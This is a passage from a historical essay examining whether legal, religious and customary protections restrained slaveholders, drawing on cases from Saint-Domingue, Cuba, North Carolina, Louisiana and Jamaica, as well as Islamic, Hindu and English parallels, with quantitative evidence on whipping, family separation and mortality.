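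The case Ghachem studies began in 1788, when fourteen slaves went to the town of Le Cap to denounce their master, Nicolas Lejeune. Lejeune had used fire to torture two women, Zabeth and Marie-Rose, whom he suspected of poisoning people on the plantation. Investigators found them in chains with terrible burns, and both soon died. The colony's governor and its chief administrator hoped to stop, "by means of a single example, the course of so many cruelties". Planters rallied to Lejeune. His supporters argued that slaves would lose their fear of all masters if he were punished, and the courts acquitted him. Three years later, slaves in the north of the colony began the revolt that ended slavery there.

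Officials and planters both feared unrest among slaves but drew opposite conclusions. A royal ordinance of 1712 against private torture had already stated that the practice frightened other slaves into deserting and caused great disorder. Planters believed that their own lives depended on terrorizing slaves. Smith had expected frightened masters to rely on terror, but he also trusted French magistrates to protect slaves, which they were unable to do in Lejeune's case.

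The crown also sometimes backed down. In 1784 it issued stricter rules for the agents and overseers who ran plantations for absent owners. Planters objected, and a year later it issued a revised version that put more emphasis on slaves' duty of respect and obedience. The king effectively pardoned earlier crimes against slaves, unless a court had already begun proceedings.

### Tannenbaum and the Cuban courts

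Frank Tannenbaum, a historian of Latin America, made the best-known case that such laws mattered. In *Slave and Citizen* (1946), he argued that Catholic Spain and Portugal brought to America an old legal and religious tradition that treated slaves as people who could receive the sacraments, marry, and become free fairly easily. English colonists had no comparable tradition of slave law, so planters could define slaves as property and little else. Tannenbaum thought the two systems differed most in how often slaves were freed, and that this also explained later differences in race relations.

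His main legal source was the Siete Partidas, a code compiled for King Alfonso X of Castile in the thirteenth century. The code described slavery as contrary to nature and encouraged judges to favour freedom. A master could not kill or wound a slave without a judge's order, even if the slave had given him cause, and could not starve a slave to death. Slaves could marry against a master's wishes, but they needed his consent to own goods or buy their freedom.

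Critics attacked almost every part of the argument. The anthropologist Sidney Mintz pointed out that English law did have a precedent in villeinage, a form of serfdom that courts still recognised in the sixteenth century. Another anthropologist, Marvin Harris, wrote that the Spanish Crown "could publish all the laws it wanted, but in the lowlands, sugar was king". By the 1970s many historians thought that work on a sugar plantation was much the same whichever country ruled the colony. They also noted that the slave population of the United States grew by natural increase, while many colonies further south had to keep importing Africans. Judged by survival, slavery in the Protestant United States may have been the milder of the two systems.

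Alejandro de la Fuente, a historian of Cuba, accepted that the laws had never reliably protected slaves from abuse, but argued that slaves who knew the law could use it. His best evidence is *coartación*, the purchase of freedom by instalments, which he traced in Havana back to 1597. Slave and owner agreed on a price, and once the slave had made a first payment, the owner could not demand more than the balance. A buyer acquired only the part that the slave had not yet paid for. In 1690 a seventeen-year-old named Juan changed hands four times, always on condition that he would be free once he had paid the remaining 200 pesos. A woman who had paid half her price was entitled to half of her own labour.

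Slaves could also give evidence in Spanish courts, and some won their cases. Owners brought 14 of the 24 appeals over slaves' freedom in Havana between 1668 and 1698, because a lower court had sided with the slave. De la Fuente warned against making too much of such cases, since the ones that left records are those in which the slave had at least some early success. Conditions in Havana also favoured slaves, many of whom hired themselves out in the busy port and kept what was left after paying their owners a daily sum. Even the sugar mills typically had only fifteen to twenty slaves each.

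As sugar plantations spread, Cuba imported more Africans between 1790 and 1860 than in the previous two and a half centuries, and most of those on plantations had little chance of reaching a court. *Coartación*, the purchase of freedom in instalments, survived mainly in the towns. Slaves who had made a first payment but were not yet free accounted for 13 per cent of all slave sales between 1790 and 1880. Veeser (2025), reviewing Claudia Varella and Manuel Barcia's *Wage-Earning Slaves*, describes how owners evaded the rules with verbal agreements and unregistered contracts that slaves could not prove. Officials often put slaves who complained in a public shelter, which hired them out and kept the wages they needed to finish paying for their freedom.

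Varella and Barcia concluded that *coartación* had become a false manumission in almost every case, although they could not find enough records to count how many slaves completed it. Their verdict may be too sweeping. Cuba's free black and mixed-race population kept growing in the nineteenth century, and de la Fuente thought natural increase could not explain all of this growth. Some slaves must still have become free, by instalments or by another route.

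### State v. Mann and the closing of the exits

In North Carolina, John Mann hired a slave named Lydia from her owner, Elizabeth Jones. When Lydia ran from a whipping, he shot and wounded her. A jury of white men found him guilty of battery, and the court fined him five dollars. In 1829 the state's supreme court overturned the conviction in *State v. Mann*. Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote that the master's power "must be absolute, to render the submission of the slave perfect". He held that a hirer had the same authority as an owner, and that courts could not punish an owner for beating a slave unless a statute forbade it.

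Ruffin admitted that this was harsh and that he could not defend it morally. He reasoned that a parent uses force for a child's own good and can also appeal to the child's conscience. A slave, he argued, knows she is working for someone else's profit, so no moral argument will convince her that she ought to. He believed that if she could appeal to a court, she would stop obeying.

Hume had expected that creatures who could not resist would depend on kindness alone, and Ruffin came close to making this a legal doctrine. He relied on existing statutes, the owner's self-interest, affection between people who had grown up together, and neighbours' disgust at cruelty. He also predicted that treatment would improve until white people so outnumbered slaves that slaves were no longer dangerous and controls could be relaxed. NCpedia, an encyclopaedia of North Carolina, describes him as one of the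 largest planters in two counties, so he had an interest in believing this prediction.

Ruffin's safeguards did little for Lydia. Mann had only hired her, so he had less reason than an owner to preserve her health, and he had not grown up with her. Ruffin left open whether Mann would have to pay for any permanent loss in Lydia's value, but that claim would have belonged to her owner, Elizabeth Jones.

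According to ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, Ruffin's ruling had little influence on later cases, although abolitionists made good use of it. In 1839 Ruffin himself upheld the death sentence of John Hoover, who had tortured his slave Mira to death. Southern legislatures also passed some laws against killing slaves and treating them cruelly, so Smith was wrong to say that slave-owning lawmakers would never do anything to soften slavery. But slaves could not testify against white people, and they were often the only witnesses to what happened on a plantation.

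The law also restrained owners who wanted to be generous. In *Bryan v. Wadsworth* (1835), Gaston found that a man who claimed to be free was still a slave, and observed that various statutes limited owners' power to free slaves. Under a North Carolina law of 1830, an owner who wanted to free a slave had to petition a court and post a bond of 1,000 dollars, and the freed person had to leave the state within ninety days. Virginia had required newly freed slaves to leave since 1806, and Louisiana banned manumission in 1857.

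Laws that limited the freeing of slaves restrained individual masters for the benefit of masters as a class. When one owner freed a slave, other owners saw the new free black neighbour as a possible helper of runaways and a bad example to their own slaves. In Rome, Seneca's friends could see former slaves like Callistus rise above the people who had sold them. The planters used their control of the law to make this rarer, and so helped to secure their own status.

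### Christian masters

In the Letter to the Ephesians, the apostle Paul tells slaves to obey their masters as they would obey Christ, and tells masters to stop threatening slaves because they too have a master in heaven. Preachers in slave societies could cite either instruction. In 1667 Virginia's assembly declared that baptism did not free a slave, partly so that owners would have no reason to keep missionaries away.

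By the nineteenth century many southern preachers taught an ethic of slaveholding that condemned abuse, overwork, sexual exploitation, the separation of families and the abandonment of the old and the sick, according to *Profits Versus Paternalism* (Porter, 2016). Churches could have enforced this ethic, since they regularly put members on trial for offences such as drunkenness and adultery. Porter read thousands of these cases from before the Civil War and found only one about the abuse of a slave. In that case the church held an elaborate public trial, acquitted the master and gave him a word of admonishment.

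The churches' most successful project was the mission to the slaves, which needed the owners' permission. Ministers won it by promising that the mission would make slaves obedient. Basil Manly Jr., a Baptist preacher in Alabama, called the spread of moral truth "the cheapest & most effective support of law & order". Some churches also adjusted their doctrine to suit the slave market. In 1835 a Baptist association on the Savannah River decided that slaves parted from a husband or wife by sale could remarry, reasoning that such a separation was equivalent to death. The decision may have been merciful to the slaves, but it spared the masters any blame.

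Porter's explanation is that reformers promised owners that humane treatment would be profitable, but cruelty was more profitable. She bases this on the historian Edward Baptist's argument that torture increased the amount of cotton each slave picked. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute the increase more to improved varieties of cotton. If they are right, Porter's account of the motive is weaker, but the church records still show that congregations rarely punished masters.

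Religion could restrain owners when a church was willing to expel them. In 1776 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia told local meetings to disown members who would not free their slaves, and within a few years nearly all members had freed them. In 1784 Methodist leaders also ordered their members to free slaves, but they met fierce opposition and suspended the rule within months. The Quakers were a small, tightly organised group, many of whom could earn a living without slaves, while the Methodists were trying to win converts across the South. Even Quakers could free slaves securely only where the law allowed it. In North Carolina, officials seized people whom Quakers had freed and sold them back into slavery.

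### Freeing slaves in Islam and serving by birth in Hindu law

Islamic law gave owners more religious reasons to free slaves than southern Protestantism did. The Qur'an presents freeing a slave as a good deed and as a way to atone for certain wrongs, such as breaking an oath or killing a believer by accident. It also encourages owners to grant a written contract, called *mukataba*, to slaves who ask to buy their freedom, if the owners see some good in them. Most jurists read this as a recommendation, so a slave could not force an owner to agree, but a judge could hold the owner to the contract once he had agreed. Under the main Sunni schools, an owner could not sell a woman who had borne his child, and she became free when he died.

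These rules lasted for more than a thousand years, often among owners who had little reason to expect to become slaves themselves. In the Ottoman city of Bursa, court records from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries show slaves in the silk trade earning their freedom by weaving an agreed amount of cloth. This suited owners, because skilled work is hard to supervise and the promise of freedom made slaves careful. The rules helped domestic servants and craftsmen most. They did not prevent the Zanj revolt. They also did not end slavery, because owners replaced the slaves they freed with captives bought from abroad.

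Hindu legal texts attach duties to birth. The best known is the *Laws of Manu*, which Brahmin scholars probably composed around the first centuries AD. In it, Brahmins, the priestly class, stand at the top of four classes, and the Shudras at the bottom exist to serve the others. A Shudra whose master releases him is still a servant, because service is his nature. He must not pile up wealth even if he can. In return, his superiors must give him, among other things, a suitable living, their leftover food and their old clothes. A householder and his wife must eat only after their guests and servants have eaten. Under an older text attributed to the sage Apastamba, a man may stint himself, his wife or his children, but never a slave who does his work.

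Kings were supposed to uphold these rules, but Brahmins interpreted them, and Manu warned kings against letting a Shudra do so. A hungry servant therefore had little hope of using the texts against his master. The people who gained most from the texts wrote them as ideals, and scholars still argue about how closely anyone followed them.

The Laws of Manu contain one idea that bears directly on the insurance argument. A Brahmin who could not fall in this life might fall in the next, while a humble Shudra could hope to be born higher, so even the most secure elite faced a possible reversal of roles. But the offences that Manu punished with the worst rebirths were largely offences against Brahmins, such as killing one or stealing his gold. The penance for killing a Shudra was one-sixteenth of that for killing a Brahmin. The men who defined the sins used the fear of a lower rebirth mainly to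 protect themselves, though it could also have protected servants.

### English gentry and the price of bread

English labourers in the eighteenth century were legally free, but landowners governed the countryside as unpaid magistrates and passed their estates to their sons. Custom and old statutes required farmers to bring their grain to an open market, where the poor could buy small amounts before dealers began buying. It was an offence to buy grain on its way to market or hoard it to raise the price. Magistrates could enforce these rules but mostly did not, and Parliament repealed the main statutes in 1772.

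In a 1971 article on what he called the moral economy, the historian E. P. Thompson argued that crowds in food riots saw themselves as enforcing the old rules. They stopped wagons, seized grain, sold it at what they considered a fair price and sometimes gave the money to its owner. The rioters had no vote and little hope of winning a lawsuit, so a riot was their way of invoking the rules. Riots often worked, with magistrates pressing farmers to lower prices and gentlemen subsidizing flour.

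Thompson thought little of this came from simple benevolence. He distrusted the word paternalism because it describes a society as its rulers liked to see it. He thought the gentry preferred well-timed gestures to steady responsibility. Denouncing a grain dealer cost a landowner little, and his own rents rose with the price of corn. Thompson gave more weight to fear, and stressed that the threat of a riot could produce relief even where none took place.

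Fear of riots could also lead the authorities to send soldiers. In 1795 they executed men of the Oxfordshire militia who had joined a food riot on the Sussex coast. The historian John Bohstedt found that riots worked best in smaller, settled towns, where magistrates and rioters knew each other and had to go on living together. In fast-growing Manchester, rioters were more likely to meet troops. So fear alone does not explain the concessions, which magistrates made where they also had a lasting relationship with the crowd.

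Parish relief is a better test of whether duty counted, because it went to people who threatened nobody. From 1601 every parish had to tax its property holders to support its poor, and the old and the sick received much of the money even in years without unrest. By 1803 about a million people were receiving help, more than a tenth of the population. Support for people who would never work again is some evidence that duty counted, but the tax was compulsory. A pauper turned away by the parish officers could also appeal to a magistrate, who was usually richer than the officers and less worried about the tax bill. In 1834 Parliament, still dominated by landowners, cut relief sharply and tried to limit help for the able-bodied to the workhouse.

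### Which rules had effect

Louisiana offers something like a natural experiment on slave law, because it passed from France to Spain and then to the United States within about forty years. Free people rose from 3.5 per cent of the black population when Spain took over to 12 per cent by the end of Spanish rule, and Spanish officials at least occasionally enforced slaves' right to buy their freedom. After the American purchase in 1803, planters could write their own laws. Within a few years slaves had largely lost the right to buy themselves, to own property and to seek protection from a cruel master.

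Other things changed as well. One historian attributes the growth under Spain to white fathers who freed their children by enslaved women. De la Fuente objected that there were such fathers under French rule too, so they cannot explain why more people became free after Spain took over. The losses after 1803 are harder to attribute to causes other than the law, since the planters themselves wrote the new laws.

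In Spanish Louisiana, in Havana and in the English parish, a subordinate could complain to an official who did not depend on the person at fault. The official also had a fairly simple question to settle, such as whether a slave had paid the balance. A ban on torture was much harder to enforce because a court had to believe a slave's account of what had happened on the master's own land. In Saint-Domingue the ban failed even when the governor wanted a conviction. The rules that worked also cost the elite fairly little money. A Roman owner forced to sell a slave kept the price, and a Cuban owner could use the instalments to buy someone else.

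Protective norms did not require masters to imagine themselves as slaves. They survived for centuries under elites that had little fear of trading places with the people below them, so security alone did not destroy them. But they had the most effect where someone outside the estate could enforce them, and planters who gained control of the law soon removed the claims that slaves had been able to enforce. Planters kept the language of kindness, and southern ministers urged masters to be humane in the same decades that southern legislatures made it harder to free a slave.

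## Plantation records from the American South and the British Caribbean

Historians have used diaries, lists of births and deaths, slave traders' bills of sale and inventories of dead owners' estates to find out whether planters' conduct matched their kind language. Historians of the British Caribbean have similar papers, and they can also compare owners' conduct before and after Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Caribbean planters bought Africans in large numbers until the ban, and after it they had to manage with the slaves they already had.

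### Genovese's bargain

Eugene Genovese's *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974) is the best-known argument that planters were sincere when they talked of caring for their slaves. Genovese, a Marxist, thought that planters who lived among their slaves and knew what abolitionists wrote about them needed a justification they could believe, and found it in paternalism. Johnson, in *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five*, explains that Genovese tied this ideology to the years from 1831 to 1861, when reformers among the slaveholders tried to save slavery by making it more humane. Many masters felt betrayed when their slaves left at the end of the Civil War. Genovese took this as a sign that the masters had meant what they said and had needed their slaves' gratitude to think well of themselves.

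In Genovese's account, slaves treated the master's gifts as their dues. If he had given them Sundays off, a garden plot or a Christmas dinner for several years, they expected it the next year and made trouble if it did not come. If an overseer drove them harder than custom allowed, they complained to the master, who found it awkward to refuse while posing as a father. Genovese thought slaves gained a good deal this way, but that a slave who appealed to the master's duties half admitted that the master had rights. The protest was then about a bad overseer or a broken promise, not about slavery.

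If Genovese was right, a protective norm can last without any prospect of role reversal, because superiors want to respect themselves and subordinates learn to exploit that wish. He did not claim this for every slave society. *Genovese, Slavery and Capitalism* (Levi 2026), a recent defence, lists the conditions that set the South apart, including owners who lived on their estates and a closed African trade that forced them to rely on slaves' children. Levi also objects to the criticism that Genovese thought slaves were content. Genovese described accommodation and resistance as two forms of a single process.

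Johnson, a historian of the slave market, doubts that paternalism governed much of what planters did. He finds their kind words mostly in letters to other white people mourning slaves who had just died, complaints about slaves who left in 1865, and boasts that masters did not need the whip because they could threaten to sell people. One southerner wrote in 1838 that he governed his slaves "without the whip by stating to them that I should sell them" if they misbehaved. Johnson concludes that slaveholders were liars. He also thinks Genovese was wrong about why southern slaves rarely rose in large numbers. Slaves in the South lived on smaller, more scattered holdings than those in the Caribbean, among many more white people, and under a government committed to putting down insurrection. They could see that a revolt would fail whether or not they accepted their masters' authority.

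Historians have kept Genovese's vocabulary more than his conclusions. Johnson himself still recommends the book. Rothman, in *Historiography Rhymes*, recalls that by the early 1990s graduate students routinely read it alongside James Oakes's *The Ruling Race* (1982), which portrayed slaveholders as individualistic profit-seekers with less and less use for paternalism. Newer historians of slavery and capitalism have gone further in the same direction, which provoked Levi. Historians may never settle whether planters were sincere, but they can more easily check whether slaves could rely on customary protections.

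### One diary, two verdicts on the whip

Bennet Barrow, a second-generation master, owned Highland plantation in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana. According to Watkins, in *The Diary of Bennet H. Barrow, Louisiana Slaveowner*, Barrow's father settled in the area at the end of the 1790s, when it was still wilderness, and died when Barrow was nineteen. In his diary for 1840 and 1841, Barrow recorded 160 whippings that he gave or ordered.

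The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used Barrow's diary in *Time on the Cross* (1974), which argued that planters got work out of slaves mainly with rewards. They reported an average of 0.7 whippings per field hand per year. In reply, the historian Herbert Gutman calculated from the same 160 entries that Barrow had somebody whipped every four and a half days on average.

Neither calculation is dishonest, but Fogel and Engerman's contains a mistake. According to San José State University's account of the dispute, they took the number of slaves from an inventory of 1854, when Barrow died owning 200, about 120 of them workers. The 1840 census lists only 129 slaves, implying about 77 field hands. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise, adds that Barrow whipped 60 of those 77 at least once in 23 months.

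| Way of counting Barrow's 160 whippings | Result |
|---|---|
| Per field hand per year, assuming 120 hands | 0.7 |
| Per field hand per year, with about 77 hands | 1.03 |
| Field hands whipped at least once in 23 months | 60 of 77 |
| Average time between one whipping and the next | 4.56 days |

San José State University's account concludes that, even after the correction, the average slave was not whipped often. Whether that is so depends on the period considered, since at Barrow's rate someone who worked in his fields for thirty years could expect about thirty whippings. Whippings also frightened those who were not whipped, and everyone at Highland lived with them all year round. Gutman's figure is a better guide to that fear, while the corrected average is a better guide to how often a particular person was whipped.

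The diary also contains evidence for Genovese. At Christmas in 1838 Barrow paid his slaves over 500 dollars, and in 1840 he gave them 700 dollars, about nine dollars each if he divided it among the field hands. He also provided dinners and let people go to town. In the hard winter of 1842 he provided food and drink but said he could afford nothing more, and for the next two Christmases he recorded no celebration. By the end of December 1845 he was tired of the holidays and complained that his slaves "want too much, Human nature". They had evidently come to regard the holiday as theirs, much as Genovese said slaves did, but they could not make Barrow provide it when money was short.

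Barrow also punished slaves at Christmas. In 1839 he planned to exhibit a slave named Dennis, whom a neighbour's overseer had just caught, on a scaffold in the middle of the slave quarter on Christmas, with Dennis wearing a red flannel cap. After the dinner that followed the 700-dollar Christmas, he inspected his guests' manners in the ballroom and jailed several of them for rudeness. He probably saw no contradiction between the dinner and the jail. Few planters kept such careful notes, so nobody can say whether he used the whip more or less than his neighbours. His diary does show that an owner could honour custom at Christmas and still whip most of his workforce.

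### Families and the market

The sale of slaves is a better test of paternalism than whipping, because a planter who called his slaves family could usually choose whether to sell them. *The Economics of African American Slavery* (Sutch 2018), by an economist who took part in the arguments over Fogel and Engerman's *Time on the Cross*, reviews what those arguments established. Fogel and Engerman had maintained that the slave trade broke up few families. If most slaves who moved west had travelled with their owners, whole plantations might have moved together. Michael Tadman, a historian of the trade, calculated that professional traders had instead bought 60 to 70 per cent of the slaves who crossed state lines. The economist Jonathan Pritchett put the share at about half.

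Traders mostly wanted young people. Using Tadman's range, Sutch calculated that a Maryland teenager in 1850 had a 12 to 16 per cent chance of being sold to a trader before 1860. In South Carolina the chance was 8 to 11 per cent. If each child independently faced a 14 per cent chance, a Maryland mother with three teenagers had a 36 per cent chance of losing at least one of them to a trader in those ten years. Local sales added to this risk. Stephen Crawford estimated from the recollections of former slaves that about a fifth of slave children were sold away from their families by the age of sixteen.

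Records from the New Orleans market also suggest that sales often separated families. In a sample of 5,785 sales, only 40 included a husband and wife together, and another 94 were of mothers with one or more of their children. In more than three-quarters of the sales, the buyer bought only one person. The sample overstates how often families were separated across the South, because traders picked young adults who would sell for enough to cover the voyage. But nearly three-quarters of the children aged four to thirteen whom traders shipped to New Orleans travelled without their mothers.

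Planters often blamed these sales on debt or death, and death was one of the main causes. Southern courts held that executors had a duty to the heirs to get the highest price for an estate's slaves, even if that meant selling family members separately. Court-supervised sales made up about half of all slave sales in South Carolina, according to the legal historian Thomas Russell. Even if a master had refused all his life to divide a family, the law that protected his children's inheritance could push his executors to do so after he died.

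Tadman thought planters could believe in their own kindness because they gave most of their attention to a few favoured slaves, such as drivers and senior house servants. They kept these slaves' families together and judged themselves by how they treated them, while selling field hands with little thought. This would explain how men who sold children could also write letters full of real affection.

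Sutch offers a harsher explanation. He argues that cotton planters who were unwilling to overwork or sell their slaves earned too little to compete, and that people without such scruples replaced them. The argument is strongest for men who had bought land and slaves on credit and had to pay their creditors. It is weaker for an heir who owned his estate outright, because he could earn less than his neighbours indefinitely without being forced to sell anyone. If inherited wealth made masters kinder, such heirs should have sold fewer people than planters in debt. The New Orleans bills of sale do not separate the two groups, so they cannot be used to test this.

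### Children too young to work and adults too old

An owner gained nothing in the current year from feeding an infant. Many children died, and those who survived became valuable workers only years later. In *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves*, Steckel used plantation lists of births and deaths to investigate why so many young slave children were in poor health. He traced the problem to the months before birth. Women worked hard through pregnancy, especially during planting, hoeing and harvest, and faced seasonal diseases and shortages. Babies soon received starchy food in place of some of their mothers' milk, often from dirty vessels. In related work, Steckel found that newborn slaves typically weighed under five and a half pounds.

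Estimates of infant mortality have risen as methods have improved. *A Dreadful Childhood*, which Steckel first published in 1986, noted that early work from plantation records gave about 153 deaths in the first year for every 1,000 live births. A 1960s calculation from census data gave about 183. Plantation lists give too low a figure because owners often did not record babies who died within days. McDevitt-Irwin instead used the numbers of boys and girls. Baby girls survive hardship better than baby boys, so high infant mortality raises the share of girls among the surviving children. McDevitt-Irwin measured this relationship in European countries with good records, applied it to the American census, and estimated roughly 300 infant deaths per 1,000 among black Americans around 1850 to 1860. The estimate assumes that the relationship in Europe also held in the South, but it does not depend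 on owners' records.

Planters who valued slaves as property often had only a weak reason to prevent infant deaths. A one-year-old was worth only about 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a grown man. Suppose a man sold for 1,000 dollars, and that giving a pregnant woman lighter work at harvest cost her owner 20 dollars' worth of cotton but raised the baby's chance of surviving by ten percentage points. The baby's better odds would be worth only 5 to 10 dollars to the owner, so in this hypothetical case an owner following the replacement rule would leave her in the field.

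Planters also seem to have allotted food according to labour. A working hand's usual ration included about half a pound of pork a day, while planters' instructions either left children out or gave them less. Children began regular field work at about ten. Steckel found that young slave children were extremely short for their age, then grew unusually fast and made up much of the difference by adulthood. Ignorance explains part of this, since free parents also lost many babies and nobody knew much about nutrition or germs, but it does not explain why the food improved at about the age when a child could pick cotton.

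There is much less evidence about the treatment of old slaves, who offered their owners no present or future labor. Higman's (1986) *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* reports that the commissioners who valued slaves there at emancipation classed 30,088 of them, about 4.5 per cent of the total, as aged, diseased or otherwise unable to work. Their owners still listed them as property, but the count does not show how well they ate, and owners often could not legally free slaves who might become a public charge. In the South, Frederick Douglass, the most famous of the slaves who escaped, publicly accused his old master Thomas Auld of turning Douglass's grandmother out to die alone. He withdrew the charge in 1849 after learning that Auld had taken her into his home. Accounts of both abandonment and care survive, and historians have no count that would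 show which was more common.

### What a growing population proves

Apologists for southern slavery often pointed out that the slave population grew. In the nineteenth century it increased by about 25 per cent a decade without imports, while Caribbean slave populations commonly shrank by about 20 per cent. Southern planters were also safer than Caribbean ones, since white people were the majority in most of the South but a small minority on the sugar islands. The difference in population growth doesn't by itself show that security made southern planters milder.

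But a population can grow fast even while many of its children die. By Steckel's estimates, 46 per cent of slaves born alive died before they were fifteen, compared with 28 per cent of white southerners. At those rates, slave mothers had to bear about 1,330 babies for as many to reach fifteen as survived from 1,000 white births. The slave population grew as fast as the white population because women started having children young and had many, and owners profited from every child who lived.

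Adult heights are weaker evidence of good treatment than they seem. The average male slave in several large samples stood about 67 inches tall, taller than many Europeans of the time, but each sample over-represents tall people. Traders selected strong slaves for the New Orleans market. Army recruiters turned away short men, and *Toward an Anthropometric History of African-Americans* notes that 43 per cent of the black recruits in one Civil War sample came from Tennessee and Kentucky, which had the tallest white men in the country. Lists that two planters kept in the 1850s for making shirts give an average of 64.6 inches for 55 men. That sample is tiny, but it was not limited to men whom a trader or recruiter had picked out.

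The sugar parishes of Louisiana are the best place to separate the effect of the planters from the effect of the crop. Planters there lived under the same laws as other southern planters, and almost all their slaves were American-born. Yet after adjusting for people bought from other states, the slave population of these parishes fell by at least 13 per cent in the 1850s, while that of the South as a whole grew by over 23 per cent. Nearby cotton parishes had just as much malaria but no shortage of children.

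Sugar was deadly because slaves had to cut, carry and grind the cane quickly before it spoiled or froze. During the grinding season they worked up to eighteen hours a day for about seventy days. Planters therefore wanted strong men and bought about two males for every female, so the parishes had few mothers, and those they had were exhausted. Most Caribbean slaves worked on sugar, but hardly any southern slaves did. Because southern masters grew a less lethal crop, the contrast in population is very weak evidence of whether they were kinder or more secure.

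### Jamaica when replacements ran short

The Caribbean has its own test of self-interest, because the cost of replacing a slave changed there within one lifetime. Sheridan's *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* uses customs figures to show that the island's planters depended on replacements, needing some 575,000 new Africans over the eighteenth century to raise the slave population by about 250,000. Owners usually found it cheaper to buy an adult from a ship than to raise a child born on the estate.

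In 1788 Parliament began to regulate the slave ships, and in 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, though the Lords stalled the plan. Many planters who expected the supply to end bought as many Africans as they could, though they also had reason to take better care of the people they already held. Jamaica's slave imports, net of re-exports, rose from about 62,600 in the 1780s to 122,300 in the 1790s. Fear of abolition was only part of the reason. In 1791 slaves in Saint-Domingue, then the richest sugar colony in the world, began to revolt. Its production collapsed, sugar prices rose, and Jamaican planters rushed to fill the gap.

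Planters also made some changes on their estates. In these years Jamaica's assembly exempted mothers with six living children from hard labour, and in 1798 the Leeward Islands set minimum rations and restricted heavy work for pregnant women. Whether slaves benefited much has long been disputed, partly because few records describe what they ate. Ward (2018), in *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery*, used the heights of runaways and former slaves held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. A person's height depends partly on food, illness and work in childhood, so it provides evidence about those years even where the estate left no record of what children ate.

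Ward found that adults born in Jamaica became taller over the period and that their height advantage over African-born adults widened. The comparison helps rule out a change in how workhouse clerks measured people, which should have affected both groups. The workhouse records are poor on ages and include too many people from the towns, so Ward checked them against estate papers and measurements from the eastern Caribbean. Ward concluded that slaveholders had deliberately improved conditions.

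Slave registers provide further support from the last years of slavery. The British government required every slave colony to register its slaves, mainly to catch illegal imports. In *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, Ward (2022) analyzed Africans separately from slaves born on the island. Overall, deaths exceeded births by a widening margin, mainly because the last generation of Africans was growing old with nobody arriving to replace them. Earlier historians had taken the widening margin as a sign that treatment was getting worse, but slaves born in Jamaica were replacing themselves by the late 1820s, and many more of their infants survived.

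An infant in 1825 would do little useful work before the mid-1830s, so planters who spent money on such children evidently expected to own them for a long time, despite the campaign against slavery in Britain. As the replacement rule predicts, secure ownership and the high cost of replacing enslaved people together led these planters to provide better care, even if they felt no more sympathy.

Morgan (2006) gives a less favourable reading in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, blaming poor diets and the harsh routine of sugar work for the failure of the island's slave population to reproduce itself. Morgan's period starts earlier, when most of the deficit arose, which may explain some of the disagreement. Other changes may also have reduced the deficit. Sheridan found that the annual excess of deaths over births had already fallen from 3.6 per cent in the early eighteenth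 century to 2 per cent at its end, as more slaves were island-born and more were women.

### Mesopotamia

The Mesopotamia estate shows who suffered when planters adjusted to a shrinking supply of slaves. Its absentee owner, Joseph Foster Barham II, hated the slave trade and voted in Parliament to abolish it. In 1792, fifteen years before the ban, he stopped buying newly arrived Africans. Brasenose College's *Did abolition of the transatlantic slave trade damage enslaved women's health* summarises Simon Smith and Martin Forster's findings from the estate's papers, which record the ages, health and jobs of 1,099 slaves between 1762 and 1832.

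Women who came to the estate after 1792 had a risk of death 55 to 75 per cent higher than women who had come earlier. With no new African men arriving, managers sent more women to the cane fields. Comparing the death rates of field workers and others would understate the danger of field work, because managers moved people out of the fields when their health failed, and those people then died in lighter jobs. Smith and Forster allowed for this by estimating how long each person would have lived without field work. They found that continuous field work shortened survival by about 30 per cent, so a woman who would otherwise have lived twenty more years could expect about fourteen.

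Field work may not account for all of the extra deaths. If the risk of dying were the same every year, shortening survival by 30 per cent would mean a risk about 43 per cent higher, which is less than the rise at Mesopotamia. Many of the earlier women had also worked in the fields. This is only a rough check, but the work itself may have become harder as the estate tried to keep up output with fewer men.

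Rising heights and rising deaths can both be real, because they describe different people at different ages. A tall adult in a workhouse in 1830 had eaten better as a child than someone of the same age forty years earlier. The women who died at Mesopotamia had mostly gone into the fields as adults. Rations for children could improve while managers worked the children's mothers harder, because a planter who could no longer buy African men needed children as his future workforce and women to do the men's work in the meantime.

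The other colonies had the same shortage of men. According to Higman, although ships in the last decades of the slave trade carried 150 to 180 males for every 100 females, most colonies had a female majority after 1815. Planters reserved the skilled jobs in the workshops and the boiling house almost entirely for men, so women had to fill the field gangs.

Mesopotamia was a single estate, so it cannot overturn Ward's findings, which draw on height data from a large part of the island. But it shows that an owner's sympathy could fail to help the people he owned. Foster Barham seems to have cared sincerely about Africans on slave ships. His decision spared those he would have bought, but his managers in Jamaica shifted the burden onto women who were already there.

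### Registers and Protectors

Caribbean planters had selfish reasons to feed children but none to let slaves complain. In 1823 the British government tried to give them one by adopting a policy of amelioration, a gradual improvement that would prepare slaves for freedom at some unspecified date. Ministers asked the colonies to stop flogging women and to stop drivers from carrying whips in the fields. Most colonies had elected assemblies of slaveholders, which delayed, protested or passed weakened versions of the reforms.

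Trinidad had no assembly. Britain had taken it from Spain in 1797 and governed it directly, so in 1824 ministers could impose the policy by royal order. Following Spanish practice, they also appointed a Protector of Slaves, who heard slaves' complaints and could go to court on their behalf. Owners could no longer flog women. They had to wait until the day after an offence before flogging a man, could give no more than 25 lashes, and had to record punishments in a book that officials inspected. Slaves could own property and buy their freedom at an appraised price even if the owner objected.

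This was outside enforcement of the kind that had done some good in Havana and Spanish Louisiana. It was weak because the government had to find officials in a colony that slaveholders dominated. Planters served as the Protector's assistants in the countryside, appraisers could set the price of freedom higher than a slave could pay, and slaves could be flogged if a magistrate judged their complaints malicious. In 1830 the government barred slave owners from serving as Protector. By then anti-slavery campaigners were losing faith that masters could be supervised at all.

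### What followed a revolt

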